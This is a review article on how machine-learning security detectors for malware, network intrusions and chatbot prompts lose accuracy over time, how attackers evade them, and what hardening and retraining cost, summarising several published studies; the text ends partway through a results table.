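# Retraining costs and portability of attack-resistant security classifiers

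## What is a robust security classifier, and which changes must it survive?

A security classifier, often called a detector, is a trained model that labels a digital input as malicious or benign. Antivirus products use these models on files, intrusion detection systems use them on network traffic, and companies that run AI chatbots use them to screen incoming prompts for attempts to make the chatbot misbehave.

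A detector learns from examples collected at a particular time and place, but it has to work later, sometimes elsewhere, and against people who want it to fail. A robust detector keeps working when something changes, so the word "robust" means little unless we specify the change. Research on attacks mostly uses the word for resistance to deliberate disguise. People who run detectors also worry about other changes, because a detector that nobody can fool today may be out of date next year, and each update costs money.

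### From input to alarm

Models compute with numbers, so the object must be converted into a list of numbers, called features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this conversion as a function φ(z) = x, which maps an object z in the problem space (real files, traffic or text) to a vector x in the feature space.

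The vector's contents depend on the object. For Windows programs, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for testing malware detectors, represents each file as 2,568 numbers. Some count how often each byte value occurs. Others record header fields, matches for 76 telling strings or patterns, details of the digital signature, and a parser's warnings about a malformed file. Android detectors more often use a long row of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages or calls a given system function. Network detectors mostly work on flows. A flow is the traffic of one connection, summarised by figures such as packet sizes, flags and timing, as Campos (2026) explains in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. For prompts, developers often write no such list, and a language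 model computes its own internal numbers from the text.

The detector computes a score from the features, usually an estimated probability that the input is malicious, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a cut-off. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, sets the cut-off for prompt filters by scoring known benign prompts and picking the value that 99% of them stay below. The filter then blocks anything at or above that value, including about one in a hundred benign prompts of the same sort. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more benign prompts, even though the model hasn't changed. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, therefore judge the ranking of prompts separately from the decision to allow or block them, because a filter can rank prompts well and still leave many attacks below the cut-off.

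A prompt filter is a separate model from the chatbot it protects. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain that this is practical because the chatbot's owner can retrain a small filter often, whereas retraining a large language model is slow and expensive.

Many detectors are supervised, which means developers train them on labelled examples of both classes. Joyce and colleagues take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each submitted file. They count a file as malicious if five or more unrelated products flag it, and as benign if none does on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The wait gives antivirus companies time to start detecting new malware, but it also delays trustworthy labels for it.

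An anomaly detector needs no labelled attacks. It models the normal behaviour of a computer, a user or a whole network and flags whatever departs from it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, notes that such a detector can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but that an intruder may slowly teach it to treat the intrusion as normal. Anomaly detectors also flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as a new backup job at three in the morning. Supervised detectors, by contrast, may give a low score to an attack unlike any in their training data. Unlike both, signature systems match traffic or files against patterns that experts wrote in advance.

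### Counting the alarms

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. People tend to misjudge these rates because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a network produces one million events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

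| Events in a day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The detector finds 90 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 non-attacks, or about 1,000, so an analyst who opens an alarm finds a real attack roughly one time in twelve. Axelsson traces this to the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge an alarm by the quality of the test and forget how rare its target is. A better detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect one would give 100 true alarms against the same 1,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, eleven times lower.

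Benign inputs also far outnumber attacks for prompt filters. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1% for filters that screen what an AI agent's tools return. That limit is common but generous, since it would allow about 10,000 false alarms a day on the network above.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 out of 1,090, or 8.3%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

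$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

In the example, the F1 score is about 0.15, because the harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. Accuracy is of little use here, since this detector would score 99.9% and one that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test data. On 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign events, the same detector raises 900 correct alarms and one false one, for an F1 of 0.95, though it has not improved. In *TESSERACT*, a framework for testing malware detectors fairly, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) therefore insist that the test data contain about as much malware as the detector would face in use. They settle on 10% for Android apps. An F1 score from a half-and-half test set is not comparable with one from a realistic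 mix.

### Four kinds of change

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a detector receives, or in how those inputs relate to the correct label. It can happen without anyone trying to affect the detector, as when a phone maker releases a new operating system, app developers switch to new libraries, or criminals move from one kind of fraud to another. In evasion, an attacker deliberately alters a malicious input so that it still works but the detector classifies it as benign. The two overlap in practice because malware authors rewrite their programs partly to avoid detection, as McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *REPLICANT*. Some of what looks like drift in a dataset is therefore the result of earlier evasion.

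The other two changes are moving the detector to another network or site, such as from a bank to a university, and moving it to another kind of data, such as from programs to traffic or text. Researchers use the word "domain" for both the network or site and the kind of data. A detector's features keep their meaning on another network, though their typical values shift, but they may not exist in another kind of data.

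A detector can withstand any one of these changes and fail at another. For example, McFadden and colleagues describe APIGraph, an Android feature format that helps detectors resist drift. It groups system functions that do similar work, so an app can switch to a newer version of a function and still produce the same feature. This slows the detector's ageing, but an attacker can still add harmless code to a malicious app until its feature vector as a whole looks benign.

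Suppose developers train a malware detector so that attackers can no longer evade it by adding harmless code. A year later, a new family of banking malware appears that steals money through a phone feature hardly anyone used when the developers collected their data. The detector may miss this malware even though it isn't disguised.

An office's staff might retrain their intrusion detector every week to keep up with drift there. If they then install it in a factory, where machines exchange short messages at fixed intervals all night, ordinary traffic may trigger false alarms. The detector may also have learned shortcuts, which are features that predicted the label in the office data only because of how the staff collected that data.

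Finally, a detector that works on both office and factory networks has survived a change of network, but it cannot classify prompts, because text has no packet sizes. The same problem arises between much more similar kinds of data. In the format that Joyce and colleagues describe, only 696 of the 2,568 numbers carry information about a file that is not a Windows program, since the rest describe parts that a PDF or an Android app does not have. Developers can reuse a method of defence on a very different kind of data, but they have to apply it afresh.

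### Hardening, and who decides what an attacker can do

Hardening means training a detector on altered malicious inputs so that it resists evasion. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image recognition. In a form close to the one McFadden and colleagues use for malware, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

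Here x is a training example with correct label y, drawn from the data D, and f is the detector, with adjustable parameters θ. The loss L grows as the detector's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender expects an attacker to be able to make.

The inner step, the maximum, is an attack that searches the allowed variants of each malicious file for the one the current detector gets most wrong. The outer step, the minimum, is training, which adjusts θ to lower the average loss on those worst variants. Training changes the detector, so a different variant may now be the worst one, and the search starts again.

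For neural networks, Mądry and colleagues search in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the example back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, also describe a simpler procedure, adversarial retraining, in which the defender generates altered examples once, adds them to the training data and trains again. This suits older kinds of model as well as neural networks, but the attack used in training does not adapt to the improved detector.

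If the loss is small for every allowed variant, no allowed attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the formula's great merit. It is valuable, but it requires the search to come close to the true worst case and the real attack to lie inside Δ(x). The first condition is hard to confirm when the set of variants is huge.

The defender chooses Δ(x) in advance, based on a belief about what attackers can do. For images, a natural choice is to allow a small change to each pixel, because the picture must look the same to a person. Programs have no such limit, because a file can double in size and still do exactly the same thing. If the defender allows for added code but not for rewritten code, training gives no assurance against rewriting. The assumption can also become outdated, since attackers learn new techniques while the detector stays the same.

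### Altering the numbers or altering the file

A feature-space attack changes the vector x directly, whether or not a real file or flow could produce the result. A problem-space attack changes the real file, flow or text while keeping it working. Changing the vector is much easier, but the result may not correspond to a working app or a possible flow. For example, if an attack switches off the entry for a permission that a malicious app needs, the vector describes an app that cannot do its job. If an attack lowers a flow's average packet size without changing its total bytes or packet count, the three values are inconsistent.

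The difficulty arises because φ generally has no inverse. Different files may map to the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no file. An attacker who wants to change a single feature in a real program usually has to insert code that also adds other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

They also set out four requirements for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the malicious behaviour must survive it, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must withstand ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs. Dyrmishi and colleagues add a middle category, the constrained feature-space attack, in which the attacker changes feature values but follows rules about which features are fixed and how the others must fit together. How realistic the attack is depends on how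 complete those rules are.

The choice of attack affects hardening because the inner step of the formula can use any of these attacks, and the detector learns from whatever variants that step produces. Realistic variants take far more work to generate, so defenders are constantly tempted to train on unrealistic ones.

### Scoring resistance and ageing

The attack success rate is the share of normally detected malicious inputs that evade the detector after an attacker alters them. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and 180 of those 900 evade it after alteration, its attack success rate is 20%. Excluding the 100 files it missed anyway separates failures under attack from ordinary detection failures, but it can make a poor detector look better than it is. A detector that catches 500 of the 1,000 files and then misses 50 of those after alteration has an attack success rate of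 only 10%, yet it still catches only 450 files, compared with 720 for the first detector. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. McFadden and colleagues allow twenty queries to the detector per file, and a larger allowance could only raise the rate.

For ageing, Kan and colleagues use the area under time, or AUT. They train a detector once, test it separately on each later period, usually a month, and take the average height of the resulting curve:

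$$\text{AUT}(P, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P(X_{k+1}) + P(X_k)}{2}$$

P(X_k) is the chosen score, often F1, in the k-th period, and N is the number of periods. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has an AUT of 0.70. The result is meaningful only if every training file is older than every test file. Otherwise, the detector learns from data that would not have been available at the time. Malicious and benign test files must also come from the same months, or a detector can score well by telling old software from new.

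A detector that scored 0.7 in all four months would also have an AUT of 0.70. The average doesn't show that the other detector is getting worse quickly, so anyone deciding when to retrain needs the monthly scores as well.

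## How fast do detectors lose accuracy, and can they be built to age more slowly?

Many malware detection studies never tested their detectors separately on files from later months. They reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 from tests that mixed old and new files.

### Why random splits hide decay

Researchers usually test a detector with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the dataset, cut it into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until every part has served as the test. This gives a fair estimate if future data resemble past data. But malware comes in families whose members share code and behaviour, and shuffling puts a few members of almost every family into the training set. The detector then only has to recognise relatives of programs it has trained on, whereas in use it would meet new families.

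Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured the difference in 2018, in the first version of TESSERACT, which Kan and colleagues later extended. The 2018 study retested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, a linear model that reads yes-or-no features such as permissions and function calls, had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The F1 of MaMaDroid, whose features describe which functions call which, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

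A researcher who tests files in the right time order can still miss the decay by breaking TESSERACT's other rules, which require malicious and benign test files from the same months and a realistic share of malware. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on files in the right time order when 90% of both the training and test apps were malicious. This is barely better than the 0.95 a detector would score on the same test by calling every app malicious.

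### How far scores fall

Kan and colleagues extended the Android test to 259,230 apps and four years of test data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, extended it to June 2025 with about 357,000 apps. For Windows, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, used BODMAS, a public dataset that records when each file first appeared. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, used UGR'16, a set of traffic records from a Spanish internet provider. In each case, the detector remained unchanged after training.

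| Source | Data | Trained on | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | Android apps | 2014 | F1 0.72 in 2015 | 0.39 in 2018 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Android apps | 2014 | macro-F1 0.86 in 2015 | 0.62 in early 2025 |
| Saul and colleagues | Windows programs | up to September 2019 | F1 0.975 at the start | 0.91 a year later |
| Gupta and colleagues | Network traffic | July | F1 0.96 in July | 0.687 in August |

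The scores in the two Android rows are not comparable, because macro-F1 averages the F1 for malicious apps with the F1 for benign apps, and the benign F1 stays high when most apps are benign. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues found fewer than 15 new malicious apps a month that year.

Yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. Drebin's three-month average stayed at about 0.75 for the first nine months. It fell to 0.50 in early 2016 and 0.31 in early 2017, climbed back to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, and then dropped to 0.14 in the fourth. Anyone who had tested the detector for only the first nine months would have expected it to last much longer. The choice of model made little difference over four years. A neural network with the same features looked more durable than Drebin over the two years of test data in the 2018 study, but over the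 full four years the network averaged 0.49 and Drebin 0.50.

Most of the early loss in accuracy came from missed malware. In 2015 and 2016, Drebin raised 596 false alarms but missed 3,716 malicious apps. Analysts can easily overlook this kind of decay because missed malware raises no alarm.

Windows detectors aged more slowly. The one that Saul and colleagues tested held up for about eight months before its detection rate dropped sharply, and Kan and colleagues found weaker drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. In *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Zhang (2024) found that a detector's F1 fell by 17% in January 2018 on EMBER, an older Windows dataset, and stayed low. EMBER's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data, so part of that fall reflects how they picked the files rather than drift.

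The network detector lost more than a quarter of its F1 in one month. The same kind of model scored 0.93 after Gupta and colleagues trained it on August data, so the drop wasn't simply due to August traffic being harder to classify. This comparison covers only one pair of months at one provider, so it doesn't give a general monthly rate of decay. The detector also sorted traffic into several classes, so some of the loss may come from confusing one attack with another, which would still have produced an alarm.

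### What changes between training and use

New malware families are the most obvious cause. Saul and colleagues checked whether the files that their Windows detector missed belonged to families in its training data. Four of the twelve test months show the pattern:

| Month | Share of malware from new families | Missed, known families | Missed, new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% |
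| April 2020 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 10.2% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% |

At first the detector missed half of the malware from new families, but those families were rare. Its miss rate for all malware, with new and known families weighted by their share of the total, rose from about 5% in October 2019 to about 17% in September 2020. Known families account for roughly four-fifths of that increase. In July 2020 the detector did better on new families than on known ones.

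Known malware families change because their developers keep rewriting them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Airpush, a family of Android adware whose 2014 version used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours. Android 8 restricted background activity, so a later version used system broadcasts to trigger its notifications. The purpose was the same, but some of the features were different. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the ordinary detector's score fell from 0.91 to 0.71 on known families and from 0.90 to 0.66 on families absent from training. New families added to the decline, but most of it would have happened without them.

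Rewritten programs can also contain features that did not exist when the developers built the detector, such as calls to a new library. Zhang tested how much these new features matter, using Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Every month, Zhang retrained two versions of a neural network on the latest three months of data. One version kept the 20,000 features selected at the start, and the other used a freshly selected list. Their scores were almost identical and stayed high, even though the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any app by the end. Most of the decay in the detector that Zhang never retrained must therefore have come from changes in how existing features relate to malware, which retraining can correct without a new feature list.

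Benign software also changes, which causes false alarms. The unchanged Drebin detector raised 596 false alarms in 2015 and 2016 and 2,605 in the following two years, though it also checked roughly twice as many apps. Gupta and colleagues compared two public network traffic datasets from 2017 and 2018 and found that benign traffic differed more than any type of attack. But the 2018 data came from a much larger test network, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to time.

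A detector's F1 score can fall when malware makes up a smaller share of the samples, even if the detector works as well as before. This cannot explain much of the Android decay above, since Kan and colleagues kept the share of malware between 8% and 12% in every month. But it could easily mislead an operator who compares F1 scores from different periods. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates of the share of malware among Android apps that ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

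In network data, entire types of attack may be missing from the training set. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint, tries to separate this problem from gradual drift. It uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of staged traffic from ten days in which different attacks ran on different days, and splits it in three ways:

- A random split gave a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.82, depending on the model.
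- Training on the earliest 60% of each type of traffic and testing on the latest 40% gave about the same.
- Cutting the whole dataset at one moment, whatever the type of traffic, gave about 0.02. Seven types of attack were then absent from training.

The preprint concludes that unseen attacks, not gradual drift, caused the collapse. That is right for this dataset, but the design could hardly have led to another conclusion, because ten days leave little time for gradual drift. Each attack also ran only on particular days, so the last 40% of its data may come from the same session as the first 60%.

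The size of the collapse also partly reflects the scoring method. The models had to choose one of 15 classes, and a model cannot choose a class that was absent from its training data. It therefore scores zero on a new attack even if it labels it as a different attack. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports nearly constant predictions, which suggests that the models did classify most new attacks as benign, but a macro-F1 of 0.02 doesn't prove it. The experiment is good evidence that a random split can hide a failure to detect new attacks, but weak evidence about drift over months. The Windows figures above suggest that changes within known families can matter more.

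### Designs meant to age more slowly

The easiest adjustment is to change the mix of training data. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set from 10% to 55% by leaving out benign apps. The average detection rate in the first two test years rose from 49% to 69%, but false alarms rose from 596 to 2,970. F1 improved from 0.61 to 0.64 over two years and only from 0.50 to 0.51 over four. The detector flagged more apps as malware but aged much as before.

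The APIGraph feature format groups Android functions with similar purposes, which is meant to slow the ageing that occurs when new functions replace old ones. When Zheng and colleagues added it to a neural network trained on 2014 apps, the score for 2015 rose from 0.859 to 0.868. By 2018 the gain was zero, and it stayed negligible through 2025. This fits Zhang's finding that new features cause little of the decay, although Zheng and colleagues, who ran the comparison, developed a rival method.

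That rival method, TIF, changes how the detector is trained. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the features which best separated malicious from benign apps in 2014 remained useful for years, even though the detector's scores fell. Because ordinary training pools the whole year's data, it gives weight to any feature that helps on average, including those that work only for a while.

TIF divides the training data by month instead. In a first stage, the model learns to group apps around several reference points for each class, so that very different malware families need not form a single cluster. The second stage adds a penalty on cues whose value varies from month to month:

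$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\left\|\nabla_{s_e} R^e(s_e \cdot g)\Big|_{s_e = 1}\right\|^2$$

Here E is the set of months, g is the model's output and R^e is its average loss on apps from month e. The number s_e multiplies the output, and the gradient measures how much that month's loss would change if the output were slightly stronger or weaker. Suppose the model uses a cue that was reliable in March but not in October. Its output will be too weak for March and too strong for October, so both gradients are far from zero and the penalty is large. Training then pushes the model towards cues that are equally reliable in every month.

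With TIF, the score for 2015 rose from 0.859 to 0.928, and the score for early 2025 rose from 0.616 to 0.654. More than half of the 2015 gain came from the first stage alone. TIF raised the scores but did not slow their decline. Between 2015 and 2018, they fell by 0.13 both with and without it. But because it started higher, the TIF detector in most years scored about as well as the ordinary one had one to three years earlier.

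That delay could reduce retraining. Zheng and colleagues simulated updating the detector with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 fell below 0.90. From 2015 to 2021, an existing update method needed 65 updates and TIF needed 38. The simulation assumes that the defender knows the true F1 every month, which would require more labels. It also leaves out attackers who adapt to the detector, so the results do not measure resistance to evasion.

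One method in the same comparison, T-stability, did slow the decline. It restricts the influence of features whose usefulness changes over time. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to the linear Drebin model, the score for 2015 fell from 0.858 to 0.824, but the score for 2022 rose from 0.616 to 0.687, almost the same as TIF achieved that year with a neural network. T-stability is a poor choice for a team that retrains every year, because each new detector would start with a lower score and be replaced before the benefit appeared. It makes more sense for a device that rarely gets updates.

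Trident classifies Windows files by what they do when run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records behaviour such as which processes a file starts and which settings it changes. Malware authors can easily rearrange a file's bytes, but they have more trouble changing its behaviour without spoiling the attack. Saul and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, write detection rules from the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious files. It wrote 13,998 rules, and they kept the 8,648 that ran properly and flagged none of 7,006 benign files.

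The filtering matters because the language model produces too many false positives on its own. In a trial on 1,000 reports, it caught 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign files. For instance, it treated a change to the internet proxy settings as a sign of malware, although 2.3% of benign programs make such a change. Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model's classification of the report and an ordinary detector that examines the file without running it.

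The ordinary detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year, while Trident's was 0.975 at both the start and the end. Trident's average false positive rate was also lower, at 0.03% against 0.1%. In the final month, the rules missed 3.4% of malware from known families when the language model classified unclear cases, while the ordinary detector missed 15.3%. Monthly retraining on a small number of new labels did nearly as well as Trident, with an average F1 of 0.978 against 0.982.

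The BODMAS files end in 2020, but the training data for Trident's language model run to January 2025 and may include later reports on those malware families and their techniques. Trident was therefore not really a detector frozen in September 2019. By TESSERACT's standard, part of it was trained on data from after the test period.

Saul and colleagues used malware that first appeared in 2026 to check whether memorised files explained the high detection rate. They wrote new rules from one part of the 2026 collection and tested them on the rest. The new rules caught 93.9% of the malware, close to the 94.2% that the rules alone caught on BODMAS, so memorisation probably does not explain the high rate. But because the rules were written and tested on malware from the same collection, the check doesn't show how well they would work a year later. It also included no new benign files, so it couldn't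 measure false alarms on recent software.

Trident also takes longer per file, since a sandbox run can last five minutes or more. Malware that recognises the sandbox may do nothing suspicious there. The malicious files that the rules missed had much shorter behaviour reports than the ones they caught. Saul and colleagues expect companies using Trident to handle the easy files with other tools first.

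## Does hardening last as software and attackers change?

Hardening can weaken through drift or because attackers find alterations the defender didn't train on. McFadden and colleagues tested both effects on Android malware detectors. They also hardened the detectors again at every update to see whether this kept them accurate and hard to evade.

### The attack and the first hardening

Their dataset contains 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on apps from later years. The seven include the linear Drebin model, several neural networks and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

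The attack program REPLICANT disguises a malicious app by adding pieces of code from benign apps, learning by trial and error which piece to add next. The malicious part should keep working because REPLICANT only adds code. However, McFadden and colleagues calculated how each piece changes the detector's features instead of rebuilding and running every altered app. A black-box attacker sees only whether the detector labels an app malicious or benign, and gets twenty tries per app. A white-box attacker also sees the detector's scores and features, and has no limit on tries.

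Unhardened detectors became easier to evade as they aged. Of the malware that the detectors caught, the black-box attacker succeeded on 70.0% from the same year as the training data, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. The success rate of an attacker that chose its additions at random rose even more, from 46.2% to 87.6%. An old detector presumably classifies the malware it still catches by a narrower margin, so cruder changes are enough to evade it.

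The researchers hardened a detector over fifteen rounds. In each round, they trained a new white-box attacker against the current detector, saved every altered app that evaded it during that training, and retrained the detector with those apps added to its training data. In one set of trials, the first round produced 16,209 different evading apps and the fifth only 1,717. The attacker needed more training as the detector improved, so this drop does not by itself show that the detector was running out of weaknesses. Round eleven produced 88 new evading apps when the amount of attacker training was the same in every round, but 3,444 when the researchers doubled it every five rounds.

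After fifteen rounds, a white-box attacker trained against the hardened detector succeeded on 9.9% of detected malware. APG, an older attack that picks whichever code seems to help most at each step, succeeded on 16.3%. The defender had not used APG in training.

Hardening with APG gave much weaker protection. APG still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time. Against the linear Drebin model hardened this way, REPLICANT succeeded 99.9% of the time, about the same as without hardening. APG tends to choose the same few pieces of code, so the detector learns to resist only those. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is still learning, and each successful one becomes a training example for the detector.

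The results behind these averages differed widely between detectors. The hardened random forest let through 1.9% of REPLICANT's apps and 3.7% of APG's. HCC, a neural network that learns to group similar apps together, let through 18.2% and 51.2%. A defender who had tested HCC only against the attack used in training would have badly overestimated its resistance.

### Five ways to maintain a detector

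For the main experiment, McFadden and colleagues measured accuracy and resistance month by month on apps from 2022 to 2024. They compared five regimes:

- **Static:** the defender trains the detector once and never updates it.
- **Active learning:** each month an analyst labels the 400 new apps that the detector finds hardest to classify, and the defender retrains it with them.
- **Hardening:** the defender runs the fifteen rounds at the start and makes no updates.
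- **Hardening, then active learning:** the defender hardens the detector at the start and then updates it with 400 ordinary labelled apps a month.
- **Robust active learning:** the defender hardens the detector at the start and again at every monthly update.

The table gives averages over time and over the seven detectors, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Regime | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
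|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but barely hindered the attackers. Hardening did little about drift, although it stopped almost all of the attacks. The 0.1% leaves out malware that the hardened detector missed without an attack, and there was probably a lot of it. Unhardened detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. Hardened detectors without updates had only slightly better F1, so by 2024 most malware probably got past them without any disguise.

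These scores are lower than most earlier Android results, partly because of the labels. The dataset counts an app as malicious if as few as two antivirus products flag it, so it includes many borderline cases. When the threshold was four products, the detectors missed 46.9% of the malware from 2022.

Ordinary updates after hardening undid part of the protection, raising white-box attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. The monthly update batches contained new malware but no copies of it with benign code added. The detector could therefore learn to recognise the new malware by features that a little added benign code would outweigh.

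Robust active learning adds the missing examples. Each month has four steps:

1. The detector scores the new apps, and the defender selects the 400 whose classification is least certain.
2. An analyst labels them as malicious or benign.
3. The defender runs one hardening round on the malware collected that month, training a new attacker against the current detector and saving the altered apps that evade it.
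4. The defender adds both the 400 labelled apps and the altered malware to the training data, and retrains the detector.

The third step needs more computation but no extra labels, since a malicious app with harmless code added is still malicious. F1 stayed within a point of the score from ordinary active learning, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

However, the attackers in this three-year test never changed. They learned how to choose their additions during the training period and kept the same strategy, while the defender trained a new attacker every month. In the earlier hardening test, an attacker trained against the hardened detector succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker, which suggests how much adaptation matters. Robust active learning may also resist attackers who adapt, but this experiment did not test that.

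New disguises could also escape the monthly selection. The defender requests labels for apps that the detector classifies with low confidence, but a very good disguise would lead it to classify a malicious app as benign with high confidence. The analyst might never see that app unless another tool or a victim's complaint drew attention to it.

### The cost in accuracy

Hardening lowered average F1 in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8, but the drop varied widely between models. F1 fell from 78.7 to 60.8 for SecSVM, a linear model that limits how much weight any single feature can have. It fell only from 83.3 to 81.8 for the random forest, even though that model ended up the most resistant of the seven. Defenders should therefore compare models after hardening, since the best detector before hardening may not be the best afterwards.

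Over the whole test period, hardened detectors without updates averaged a slightly higher F1 than unhardened ones (29.5 versus 26.7). McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the altered apps, which give the detector more varied malware to learn from. But the gain may simply come from the larger number of malicious examples that hardening adds to the training data. In Kan and colleagues' test, extra malware alone slightly raised Drebin's F1 but also caused many more false alarms. F1 alone cannot show which explanation is right, and an operator would want to know the number of false alarms before counting the higher F1 as a benefit.

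### When attackers gain new alterations

So far, the attacker and the defender had the same stock of benign code. To test what happens when the attacker's stock grows, McFadden and colleagues set aside half of the pieces and hardened the detectors against an attacker limited to the other half. They then gave the attacker the withheld pieces in five steps, without hardening the detectors again.

When both sides had the same half of the stock, the white-box attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time. With the full stock, it succeeded 91.3% of the time, not far below its 99.9% against unhardened detectors. Detectors hardened with APG were more vulnerable at every step, and the attacker's final success rate against them was 96.1%.

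The attacker was still using the same technique, adding code from benign apps, but the code was different. But when the defender had trained on the full stock, an attacker with the same full stock succeeded only 9.9% of the time. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular pieces of code much more than the general technique of padding malware with harmless material.

This is a serious weakness because every new benign app gives attackers more code to copy. Defenders can copy it too, and could respond by refreshing their own stock of code at each update. The three-year test didn't cover this, since both sides used the same stock throughout. It is therefore unknown how often a defender would have to refresh the stock, or whether robust active learning could keep up with an attacker who refreshed it first.

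### Is ordinary retraining enough?

Hardening reduces accuracy and takes computing time, so defenders might ask whether they need it. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that research exaggerates the threat to network intrusion detectors and encourages resource-intensive defences that real systems may not need.

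elShehaby and Matrawy's main argument is that an intruder usually doesn't know which features a network detector uses or how it processes them, whereas someone attacking an image classifier knows that it reads pixels. The intruder also gets no feedback, because only the security team sees the alarms. Some studies assume that the attacker has already broken into the detection system and can query it freely. They reply that such an attacker could use simple trial and error, and that the organisation's problem would then extend far beyond its classifier.

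Even an attacker who knew the features would have little freedom to change them. Flags and protocol numbers can take only certain values, and the victim's computer determines the features of the traffic it sends back. An altered packet may also fail to reach its destination, or may arrive but do no harm, and researchers rarely test for either problem in attack studies.

An attack takes time to prepare, so if the defender retrains every day, the detector has changed before the attacker is ready. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on three days of traffic from the staged dataset CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each day they retrained three detectors on a random sample of all the traffic so far, without any altered examples. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's detector and let it change the feature values directly, then tried the attack on that detector and on the next two days' versions.

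The table shows F1, on a scale of 0 to 1, for the step-by-step search that Mądry and colleagues use in hardening.

| Detector | No attack | Knowledge up to date | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 0.997 | 0.666 | 0.943 | 0.924 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.997 | 0.689 | 0.933 | 0.971 |
| Linear model | 0.998 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

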